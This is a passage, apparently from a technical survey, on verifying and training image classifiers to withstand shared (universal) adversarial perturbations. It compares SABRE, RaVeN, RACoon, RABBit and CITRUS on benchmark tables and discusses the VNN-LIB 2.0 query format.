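which always equals x. If two inputs in [−1, 1] differ by at most 0.1, so do their outputs. Suppose that Δ = x − x′ is positive. The first ReLU's output can then rise by up to Δ and the second's can fall by up to Δ, so the difference constraints allow y to rise by up to 2Δ, or 0.2. In reality the two changes add up to exactly Δ, because at most one of the ReLUs is active at a time. The relaxations of the separate executions are too loose near x = 0 to exclude the false value.

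The two pre-activation differences are x − x′ and its negative, so splitting on the sign of one also fixes the sign of the other. SABRE then has nothing left to split and cannot prove any limit below 0.2. Splitting on the signs of x and x′ instead gives at most four cases. In every case the network is linear for each input, so the verifier obtains the exact limit of 0.1.

Fukuda and colleagues accept this incompleteness. They argue that a reasonably difficult problem usually has more differences to split on than a verifier can process in the time available, so running out of splits rarely prevents a proof.

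### Scoring the candidates with the dual

For each subproblem, SABRE solves linear programs for the smallest and largest output difference. The programs' constraints include the relaxations of both executions, RaVeN's constraints on the differences, and the signs fixed so far. The solver also returns a pair of inputs. If the real network violates the property on that pair, SABRE stops with a counterexample. Otherwise it splits on another difference.

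To choose that difference, SABRE extends BaBSR to two executions. It takes the Lagrangian dual of the linear program, which replaces the constraints with weighted penalties. The resulting bound on the output difference is a sum with three kinds of terms:

- terms for the input ranges and for the allowed difference ε between the inputs;
- terms for the biases in the affine layers;
- terms for the constants in the relaxation of each ReLU, in either execution or in their difference.

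A single backward pass through the network gives the weights. Fixing the sign of a neuron's difference changes that neuron's coefficients, and in particular removes the constant −LU/(U − L) from the relaxation of the difference. SABRE scores each neuron by how much this changes the bias and relaxation terms, and splits where the estimated improvement is largest. Each score takes constant time to compute because all the quantities are already known.

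The score can mislead because it leaves out the change in the input terms. In the network of Wang and colleagues, the relaxations of p and q each account for 0.075 of the limit of 0.25, and the biases are zero, so both neurons get the same score when p − q is treated as the output. Splitting on p lowers the limit to 0.2, as shown above, but splitting on q leaves it at 0.25, because in one of the two cases the contribution of the inputs rises by exactly the 0.075 that the split removes.

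### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on five benchmarks. ACAS Xu consists of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The other four benchmarks classify images. MNIST-F uses fully connected networks to classify digits, and MNIST-C uses convolutional ones. CIFAR uses small photographs, and GTSRB uses traffic signs. The time limit per problem was 420 seconds for ACAS Xu, 600 seconds for the MNIST networks, and 1,800, 3,600 or 7,200 seconds for CIFAR and GTSRB, depending on ε.

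Every method first ran RaVeN and split only the problems that RaVeN could not solve. ClasIS and DualIS both split on individual neurons, but ClasIS scores them with BaBSR while DualIS uses SABRE's dual. RandRS splits on randomly chosen differences. The columns to the right of RaVeN show how many more problems each method solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS | SABRE |
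|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST-F | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST-C | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 98 | 116 | 204 |

SABRE solved about twice as many additional problems as either method that splits on individual neurons. On ACAS Xu and MNIST-F, even random splits on differences did better than carefully chosen splits on individual neurons. Random splits did much worse on CIFAR and GTSRB, so the choice of neuron matters more there than the kind of split. RaVeN and SABRE together left 498 of the 817 problems (about 61%) unsolved.

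CIFAR is the exception to SABRE's lead, although Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences "consistently outperforms" splitting on individual neurons. At ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 further problems, while ClasIS and DualIS, which split on individual neurons, solved 16 each. At 2/256, SABRE solved 10, ClasIS 8 and DualIS 11, and at 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the other two solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on the differences between executions is more useful when those differences are wider. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate ε, because the domain size and the time limit increased with it. They also found that the CIFAR network has many more unstable ReLUs than the similar MNIST and GTSRB networks, so each split achieves less.

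A separate experiment on 45 problems varied how many input dimensions could change. With one eighth of the dimensions, ClasIS solved 39 problems, DualIS 40 and SABRE 41. SABRE's advantage was largest at intermediate difficulty, with half of the dimensions, where it solved 35 problems compared with 20 for ClasIS and 18 for DualIS. With all of the dimensions, ClasIS solved 15, DualIS 17 and SABRE 24. As more dimensions could change, the average number of unstable ReLUs in the two copies rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068.

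The team also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. SABRE certified a positive ε on many ACAS Xu and MNIST-F problems where the other methods certified none. On GTSRB, SABRE and ClasIS each certified the larger ε on five problems, and on CIFAR, ClasIS did so on one more problem than SABRE. Averaged over all benchmarks, SABRE led each alternative by between 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations.

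For the image networks, the "global" certificates cover only pairs of inputs near a known image. Ω was a box around one image with a radius of 2/256 to 12/256, between two and four times ε. The experiments therefore do not show that the method can handle a network's whole input domain. Each subproblem is also slow to solve. On MNIST-C, SABRE averaged about 26 subproblems and 400 seconds per solved problem, or roughly 15 seconds per subproblem.

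### Different splits for different properties

The experiments do not show whether SABRE is better than RABBit, which was not among the baselines because it verifies a different property. ClasIS imitates RABBit's choice of what to split but does not use RABBit's joint refinement or MILP.

The reason for the two choices lies in the first affine layer. Under a shared perturbation, the differences between executions are constants in that layer, so splitting on their signs would achieve nothing. The network with inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14) has only one hidden layer, so SABRE's kind of split would never apply to it, while a single split on an individual neuron completed the proof. Under global robustness, the differences can have either sign even in the first layer. One split on a difference then gives two cases, whereas fixing a neuron's state in both executions can take four.

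A verifier could use both kinds of split, and the two-ReLU network that computes y = x shows why it might need both. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that their dual could score both kinds, since it contains terms for individual neurons as well as for differences. They leave open when the verifier should switch between them.

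## Measured precision and cost against single-execution verifiers

Relational verifiers need more computation than the fastest single-execution verifiers, but they can also prove more. RaVeN and RACoon certify far more than verifiers that bound each image once. Single-execution verifiers that branch are much stronger. In one comparison, they certified more than RACoon on every network, and RABBit certified only a few percentage points more than they did.

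### Test conditions

Most of the measurements come from the papers that introduced RaVeN, RACoon and RABBit, which used very different settings.

| | RaVeN | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per batch (k) | 5, or 20 for digit strings | 20 for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10 | 50 |
| Batches per UAP result | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Underlying analysis | DeepZ, or DeepPoly for digit strings | auto_LiRPA | α,β-CROWN |
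| Limit | 5 minutes for the solver | 20 gradient steps per subset | 50 minutes per batch |
| Hardware | Intel i7 and i9 processors | Nvidia A100 GPU and Intel Xeon processor | same as RACoon |

In the RACoon tests, auto_LiRPA runs back-substitution without tuning the slopes. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are certified UAP accuracies, so higher is better.

### Against verifiers that bound each image once

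Banerjee and colleagues compared RaVeN with the I/O formulation and with DeepZ run separately on each image. On the CIFAR-10 network IBP-Small, RaVeN certified at least 25 points more than either method at every ε, and 38 points more at 4.5/255. The I/O formulation never beat DeepZ by more than one point on this network. On the MNIST network, also called IBP-Small, RaVeN's lead reached 53 points at ε = 0.15.

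The paper credits the separate checks to Khedr and Shoukry, but their tool CertiFair uses a complete verifier, so a comparison with DeepZ does not test CertiFair.

Banerjee and Singh used larger batches for RACoon. They also measured what α-CROWN certifies on its own when it tunes the slopes for each image separately. The table covers nine of their 14 networks.

| Network and training | ε | auto_LiRPA | α-CROWN | I/O formulation | RACoon |
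|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, adversarial | 0.10 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| MNIST IBPSmall | 0.13 | 74.5 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
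| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, COLT | 8/255 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall | 6/255 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |

RACoon leads in every row, but part of its lead over auto_LiRPA comes from tuning the slopes, which α-CROWN, a single-execution method from 2020, also does. Averaged over the 14 networks, auto_LiRPA certified 46.9%, α-CROWN 53.4% and RACoon 59.9%, so α-CROWN achieves half of RACoon's gain. On IBPSmall for CIFAR-10, α-CROWN achieves 12 of the 22 points that RACoon gains.

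The I/O formulation and α-CROWN both improve on auto_LiRPA. Sharing δ, as the I/O formulation does, helped more on the networks with ordinary training, while tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, helped more on those trained using interval bounds.

The Hamming-distance results follow the same pattern. For a string of 20 digits, the table gives the largest number of wrong digits that each method could not rule out, so lower is better.

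| MNIST network and training | ε | auto_LiRPA | I/O formulation | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.10 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| ConvSmall, adversarial | 0.12 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.15 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ConvSmall, COLT | 0.20 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| IBPSmall | 0.14 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| IBPMedium | 0.30 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

On IBPMedium, RACoon guarantees 17 correct digits out of 20, while auto_LiRPA guarantees 8. RaVeN's results for 20-digit strings come from small fully connected networks. With Tanh activations and ε = 0.3, checking each execution separately could not rule out the network misreading all 20 digits. The I/O formulation lowered the average upper bound on misread digits to 19.85, and RaVeN lowered it to 15.

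### Against verifiers that branch

Banerjee and colleagues also compared RaVeN with α,β-CROWN and MNBaB, a branching verifier that bounds groups of neurons together. On IBP-Small for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where DeepZ certified almost nothing, α,β-CROWN certified 16%, MNBaB 25% and RaVeN 37%. Average running times on this network were 39.9 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 23.1 for MNBaB and 8.4 for RaVeN.

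These figures overstate how much relating the executions helps. Both α,β-CROWN and MNBaB are complete for one execution, so with enough time they would certify the same images. The nine-point gap between them means that α,β-CROWN failed to certify some robust images within its two-minute limit per image, and MNBaB may have missed others. The hardware may also have mattered, because α,β-CROWN is built for GPUs and the listed machines are CPUs.

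For digit strings and a ReLU network with ε = 0.25, RaVeN bounded the Hamming distance by 10, MNBaB by 18 and α,β-CROWN by 18.5. On average, RaVeN took 4.9 seconds for this network, MNBaB took 209 and α,β-CROWN took 186. On the Sigmoid network, α,β-CROWN did better than RaVeN for small ε, even though the version tested could not branch on Sigmoid or Tanh. The current version can branch on general nonlinear functions, according to the tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 results for Sigmoid and Tanh may therefore understate what single-execution verifiers can now prove.

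Suresh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 50 images per batch and the same 50-minute limit for every method. It includes GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to α,β-CROWN, meaning extra linear constraints that remove parts of the relaxation that the network cannot reach.

| Network and training | ε | α-CROWN | α,β-CROWN | MNBaB | GCP-CROWN | I/O formulation | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
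| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 51.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
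| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.07 | 59.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 57.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 80.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 38.0 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 41.6 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 74.6 |

In every row, the three verifiers that branch but ignore the relation between the executions beat RACoon, which uses the relation but does not branch. Averaged over the nine networks, α-CROWN, which does neither, certifies 55.0%, RACoon certifies 57.6%, and α,β-CROWN, which only branches, certifies 68.8%. RABBit does both and certifies 73.2%.

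RABBit's lead over the best single-execution verifier in each row ranges from 0.6 to 4.8 points and averages 2.9, which is between one and two images in a batch of 50. (The paper reports a lead of 1.6 points for ConvBig, but its own figures give 1.4.) Suresh and colleagues also tracked certified accuracy over time on three CIFAR-10 networks, and RABBit stayed ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout, so its lead doesn't depend on one particular time limit.

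Even this comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the relation, because some of RABBit's extra images may be locally robust ones that the branching verifiers did not finish. A single-execution verifier that always finished would certify every locally robust image, so RABBit could beat it only on images that an attacker can defeat separately but not together.

RACoon's result is weak partly because it normally finishes in seconds and cannot use the rest of the 50 minutes. The batch size also lowers its result, because its standard setting refines at most six images. In a smaller test with batches of five, RACoon came within three points of RaVeN on all five networks, and RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN.

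### Running time

RaVeN took 3.6 to 55 times as long as separate checks on each of the nine image and digit-string networks in its main tests. Both methods used DeepZ for the images and DeepPoly for the digit strings. The large ratios were on small networks, where both methods are quick. The table gives average seconds per batch of five on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | DeepZ | I/O formulation | RaVeN |
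|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-Small | 60,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| ConvSmall | 80,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12.6 |
| IBP | 2.2 million | 36.4 | 36.6 | 200.2 |
| ConvBig | 2.5 million | 16.2 | 16.3 | 185.1 |

Banerjee and colleagues argue that extra time would not make the faster methods more precise. This is true of DeepZ and of the I/O formulation with fixed bounds. But a user with 200 seconds could run a branching verifier instead. The paper tests against two such verifiers, MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, and IBP-Small is the only image network in those tests.

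RACoon took 1.8 to 12 seconds per batch in its main UAP and Hamming tests, while the I/O formulation took at most 3.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA at most 1.9. RACoon ran on a graphics processor, so these times are a poor basis for comparing its speed with RaVeN's.

With larger batches, RACoon was sometimes faster than the I/O formulation. On the MNIST ConvSmall network with ordinary training, a batch of 50 took 4.2 seconds with RACoon and 31.8 with the I/O formulation. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, a batch of 25 took 19.4 seconds with RACoon and 91.7 with the I/O formulation. RACoon was faster because it removes images that pass the single-execution check before it calls the solver, while the tested version of the I/O formulation keeps them. The I/O formulation could also remove them, so the speed advantage is not inherent to joint refinement.

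The clearest timings for RABBit are for a looser property, which counts an image as correct if the right class has one of the two highest scores. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, α,β-CROWN certified 75% in 20.5 seconds and RABBit certified 78% in 24.3 seconds. On the MNIST counterpart, α,β-CROWN certified 89% in 11.0 seconds and RABBit certified 91% in 13.4 seconds. RABBit took about a fifth longer in both cases and certified two or three percentage points more.

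### What determines the size of the gain

As with the I/O formulation, linking the executions helps most at intermediate values of ε, where separate checks certify some of the images but far from all. With a more precise relational verifier, linking remains useful at larger ε. On the medium-sized MNIST network trained on interval bounds, for example, RaVeN's relative advantage grew with ε over the range tested.

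To compare networks on which auto_LiRPA verified different shares of images, we can divide RACoon's gain by the share auto_LiRPA left unverified. The result is 67% for IBPMedium on MNIST and 57% for IBPSmall, but only 13% for the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network with ordinary training and 10% with adversarial training.

The training method is a likely reason for the difference. Training on interval bounds makes a network's relaxations tighter, so the bounds can show that two images are vulnerable to different perturbations. Looser bounds can be negative for both images at the same δ even when the true margins are not both negative. RACoon's five largest gains over the I/O formulation were all on networks trained on interval bounds or with COLT. RABBit's main table omits IBPSmall, IBPMedium and every network trained with COLT, so its lead over branching verifiers on these networks is unknown.

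Larger batches give a relational verifier more room to improve over separate checks. Take a batch of k + 1 images and the k + 1 smaller batches formed by leaving out one image at a time. For any fixed δ, the accuracy on the full batch is the average of the accuracies on the smaller ones. The δ that is worst for the full batch may not be the worst for every smaller batch, so the full batch's worst-case accuracy is at least the average of the smaller batches' worst-case accuracies. For randomly drawn images, the expected worst-case UAP accuracy therefore never falls as k grows. At k = 1 it equals the share of locally robust images, which is also the most that separate checks can certify on average at any k.

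Larger batches may not help a verifier with limited time. Suresh and colleagues report that they raised certified accuracy on two CIFAR-10 networks. On the MNIST network trained with DiffAI, however, RACoon certified 63.0% with batches of five and 58.4% with batches of 50. The two tests used different images, but a drop is plausible because RACoon refines only a few images in each batch.

Larger batches also strengthen the guarantee for new inputs. Banerjee and Singh applied Zeng and colleagues' theorem to their own results, at 90% confidence. For IBPSmall on MNIST with ε = 0.13, RACoon's average guarantee for the whole input distribution rose from 61.5% with batches of 20 to 69.8% with batches of 50, while auto_LiRPA's rose from 47.0% to 55.2%.

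The guarantees remain weak on harder networks. For the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network with ordinary training at ε = 1/255, the average guarantee for batches of 25 was 32.3% with RACoon and 21.9% with auto_LiRPA.

### How loose the certified values remain

When two verifiers both give lower bounds on the true value, the weaker bound is too low by at least the difference between them. On the MNIST network trained with CITRUS, RABBit certified 74.6% and RACoon 44.6% on the same batches, so RACoon's bound was at least 30 points too low. Averaged over the nine networks in RABBit's main table, it was at least 15.6 points too low.

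The tables above compare lower bounds only with each other, so they can't be used to determine how loose RABBit's own bound is. The true worst-case accuracy on those MNIST batches could be 75% or 95%. Narrowing that range would require running a UAP attack on the same batches.

In the earlier tests of the I/O formulation, some networks had far higher accuracy under attack than the method could certify. This result doesn't apply directly to the later verifiers, RACoon and RABBit, because their bounds are tighter and because attacks can miss the worst perturbation.

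### Network size and randomized smoothing

The largest networks in the RaVeN, RACoon and RABBit tests have about 2.5 million parameters, and their inputs are small images. Banerjee and Singh state that their tools do not scale to networks for ImageNet, as do Suresh and colleagues, and both groups say the same of deterministic verifiers in general. Single-execution tools have been tried on larger problems. Benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition include VGG-16, which has far more than 2.5 million parameters, and networks for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, although the inclusion of a benchmark does not mean that the tools solve most of it.

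The computation a relational verifier needs grows with the number of executions as well as the size of the network. Each additional execution adds solver variables in RaVeN and requires more back-substitution in RACoon and RABBit.

Users who can accept a probabilistic guarantee can use randomized smoothing instead. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so a class that leads by a wide enough margin must remain the most frequent after the shift. The method estimates the margin by sampling, so it needs no bounds on the hidden neurons.

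Smoothing's guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It can also be wrong with a small, chosen probability, because it relies on an estimate from a finite sample. Suresh and colleagues add that smoothed models need a lot of computation to run, since each prediction requires many executions. The two relational smoothing methods they cite deal with tampering during training, one with backdoors in federated learning and the other with poisoned data. Neither method's results are directly comparable to the k-UAP results above.

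### Comparing results across papers

Results can differ considerably between papers that list the same network and ε. For the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network with ordinary training at ε = 1/255, Banerjee and Singh report that RACoon certified 58% over ten batches of ten images, six points more than auto_LiRPA. Suresh and colleagues report 45.4% for RACoon over ten batches of 50 images, 0.6 points more than CROWN.

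The choice of images can also affect the results. Suresh and colleagues exclude images the network misclassifies without perturbation, while Banerjee and Singh say they selected their inputs at random. The effect could be large on CIFAR-10, where the networks in RABBit's tests classify only 46% to 64% of unperturbed images correctly.

The papers also contain smaller inconsistencies. The RACoon paper reports that RACoon certifies 91.5% for ConvBig on MNIST in its main table but 93.0% in its appendix. The RaVeN paper gives ConvBig 13 layers and the RACoon paper gives it seven, apparently because only the RaVeN paper counts activation layers separately.

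Banerjee and Singh co-wrote all three papers, so developers of the relational verifiers ran all the comparisons above and chose the settings for competing tools as well as their own. Fukuda and colleagues, who did not develop RaVeN, ran it on their global robustness problems. That test shows that others can use the tool, but it does not check the UAP results.

### A common format for relational queries

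Independent tests usually take place at VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on comparable hardware. Until recently, its query format, VNN-LIB, was poorly suited to relational properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) noted that users could not specify hyperproperties in it without special tooling.

The workaround was to merge several copies of a network into one model. For a shared perturbation, the merged model can take δ as its only input and add it to each image internally, so a box is enough to describe the allowed inputs. The output condition is harder to write. The competition used disjunctions of conjunctions, and listing every way to misclassify all 20 images with ten classes would take 9²⁰ cases. Adding layers that compute the smallest margin for each image could avoid this.

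Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that merging also prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the model it verifies differs from the one people deploy. Version 2.0 of the format therefore lets a query declare several networks and state that one is equal to another.

A query for two images would declare the network twice, with inputs X and Z. Its assertions would place X and Z in their boxes, fix Z − X to the difference between the original images and require the network to misclassify both. A verifier proves robustness by showing that no pair of inputs satisfies all the assertions.

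Certified UAP accuracy is more awkward to express because the format has no operator for counting. To prove that at least 12 of 20 images stay correctly classified, the verifier must show that no single δ causes nine misclassifications. The most direct query lists all 167,960 sets of nine images. Each query also returns only yes or no, so finding the best certified accuracy would take several queries with different thresholds.

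Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The tools could read most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained an unknown construct. The organisers plan to move fully to the new version next year. RaVeN, RACoon, RABBit and SABRE were not among the 13 tools entered in 2026, so the competition provides no independent test of them.

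The competition's rules would also affect a UAP benchmark. A benchmark's time limits may total at most six hours, enough for only seven of RABBit's 50-minute batches. Counterexamples must satisfy the input conditions with no numerical tolerance. After a tool adds δ to two images and rounds the pixel values, the difference between the perturbed images may no longer equal the required constant, and the organisers would then reject a genuine universal perturbation. A benchmark could avoid this by allowing a tiny range for the difference or by using a merged model with δ as its input.

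## Training networks to withstand shared perturbations

How much a verifier can prove about a network depends heavily on its training. Certified training makes provability part of the training objective. Most certified training methods target per-input perturbations, and they usually lower a network's accuracy on unperturbed images. Since robustness to shared perturbations is a weaker requirement, training for it could reduce accuracy less. Xu and Singh tested this idea in 2024 with CITRUS (Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations).

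### Certified training for one execution

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against its rivals. To make the network robust to per-input perturbations, developers minimise

the average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss under a perturbation found by an attack, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training replaces it with an upper bound. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), sends the whole box of perturbed images through the network with interval arithmetic and computes

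L_IBP = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the resulting lower bound on the margin against rival class j. Lowering this loss raises the bounds, so a verifier can later certify more images.

Because interval bounds are loose, IBP also penalises the network for misclassifications that no perturbation can cause, which lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a network trained with IBP classifies only 48.9% of unperturbed test images correctly. SABR reduces the problem by running an attack on each image and propagating only a small box of radius τ around the perturbed image. This box may not contain the worst perturbation, so SABR's loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. Later certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

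### The loss under a shared perturbation

For shared perturbations, the maximum and the average change places:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ the average over images x of L(x + δ) ].

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) prove in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that this loss lies between the ordinary loss and the per-input loss. It is at least the ordinary loss because δ = 0 is allowed, and at most the per-input loss because a per-input attacker can also use the same perturbation for every input.

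The two-margin example from earlier shows how the choice of loss affects accuracy. The inputs are −0.5, of class A, and 0.5, of class B, and shifts can be as large as 1. Let the score of B minus the score of A be wx, where training chooses w. A per-input attacker can push both margins down to −0.5w, so the average loss is ln(1 + exp(0.5w)) for w ≥ 0. This is smallest at w = 0, where the two classes tie on every input and the classifier is useless. (Negative values of w give a higher loss.)

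A shared shift of 1 produces the margins −0.5w and 1.5w, and a shift of −1 produces the same two margins in the opposite order. The worst average loss is therefore

½ ln(1 + exp(0.5w)) + ½ ln(1 + exp(−1.5w)).

The shared loss has a minimum of about 0.59, at w ≈ 0.9, compared with 0.69 at w = 0. Training on it therefore keeps a classifier that gets both unperturbed inputs right.

The shared requirement is weaker than local robustness only if some errors are acceptable. If every image must stay correctly classified under every shared perturbation, every image must be locally robust, so the two requirements are the same.

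### From common perturbations to the CITRUS loss

Xu and Singh derive their loss from k-common perturbations, which cause misclassification on at least k inputs. Let δ* be the shared perturbation with the highest average loss, and let κ be the number of inputs it defeats. For any single input, the loss under δ* is at most the highest loss under any κ-common perturbation, since δ* is one of these. Every κ-common perturbation is also (κ − 1)-common, so a smaller k gives a larger set and a higher bound. If E(k) is the average over inputs of the highest loss under any k-common perturbation, then

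shared loss ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1).

E(1) is close to the loss in per-input training. E(κ) is the tightest bound, but finding κ is intractable, so Xu and Singh use k = 2. With k = 2, training ignores perturbations that make the network misclassify only one input.

Finding all the 2-common perturbations is also too expensive. However, a perturbation that defeats two images in a batch must defeat at least one image other than xᵢ, whichever image xᵢ is. The loss for xᵢ can therefore use the perturbations that defeat the other images, which still include all the 2-common ones. For each batch, CITRUS works as follows:

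1. It attacks each image xⱼ separately and records the perturbation vⱼ, whose size is at most ε − τ.
2. It adds vⱼ to every other image xᵢ in the batch and computes the IBP loss on a box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ.
3. It sums these losses and updates the weights.

SABR trains the network on each image using only that image's own perturbation, whereas CITRUS uses only the perturbations of other images. In the two-margin example with w = 1 and τ = 0.1, SABR tests the first input on shifts from 0.8 to 1, where that input's margin falls to −0.5. CITRUS tests the first input on the shifts that threaten the second, from −1 to −0.8, where the first input's margin is at least 1.3. Training with CITRUS should therefore make little change to a classifier that already classifies at least one of the two inputs correctly under every shared shift.

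The theory only partly justifies the loss. The small boxes, like SABR's, cover only part of each set of harmful perturbations. The inequalities also apply to the whole dataset, but the experiments use batches of five. A perturbation that defeats one image in five across the dataset may defeat only one image in a given batch, in which case that batch's 2-common set excludes it.

### How much accuracy CITRUS regains

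Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with IBP, SABR and TAPS, which propagates intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest. They certified the networks with RACoon on each full test set, in batches of five images. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy followed by certified UAP accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
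| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS has the highest ordinary accuracy in every row. Its lead over the best per-input method is under 0.3 points on MNIST, where there is little accuracy to regain. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 3.7 points at 2/255 and 10.3 points at 8/255, and on Tiny ImageNet it is 6.6 points.

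Certified UAP accuracy changes much less. CITRUS leads in three rows, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and trails in the other two. Its largest gain in ordinary accuracy and its largest loss in certified accuracy both occur on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There, the CITRUS network classifies about 1,070 more of the 10,000 unperturbed test images correctly than the SABR network does, but RACoon certifies about 170 fewer images for it.

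This comparison does not show that CITRUS offers a better trade-off at 8/255. The paper gives one result per method, but SABR's box size affects the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy, so a SABR network with smaller boxes might come closer to CITRUS's result. The per-input methods date from 2021 to 2023, so the comparison also leaves out later improvements.

An ablation gives more direct evidence. When Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation back into the loss at 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified UAP accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. They do not report a control that replaces the other images' perturbations with random ones of the same size. Such a control would show whether the relation between the images matters.

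Box size and batch size also control the trade-off. Increasing either lowers ordinary accuracy and raises certified accuracy. With batches of two, each image is exposed to only one other image's perturbation, and certified accuracy is low. Certified accuracy rises quickly as the batch grows, then levels off.

Larger batches also make training slower. A batch of b images needs b(b − 1) boxes, so the work per batch grows quadratically, but the number of batches falls and the work per pass through the data grows only linearly. This may explain why Xu and Singh call the growth quadratic while Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*, call it linear. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS trained for 1,185 minutes and SABR for 238, a ratio of about five. (Both papers print 4.21, which matches the CITRUS time for 2/255.)

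### Adversarial training with a shared perturbation

Adversarial training regains more accuracy, but without a proof. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), recomputing a universal perturbation at every training step can make training take N + 1 times as long, where N is the number of attack iterations. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by keeping one perturbation throughout training. Each step updates the weights to lower the loss on a batch, then updates the perturbation to raise it. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

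The team trained CIFAR-10 networks with pixel changes of up to 8 on a scale to 255 and attacked them with universal perturbations.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under universal attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Adversarial, per-input | 87.25 | 86.1 |
| Adversarial, universal | 94.28 | 91.6 |

Per-input adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about 8 points. Universal training regained 7 of those points and produced networks that resisted the attack better. This is strong evidence that training for the weaker requirement can preserve accuracy.

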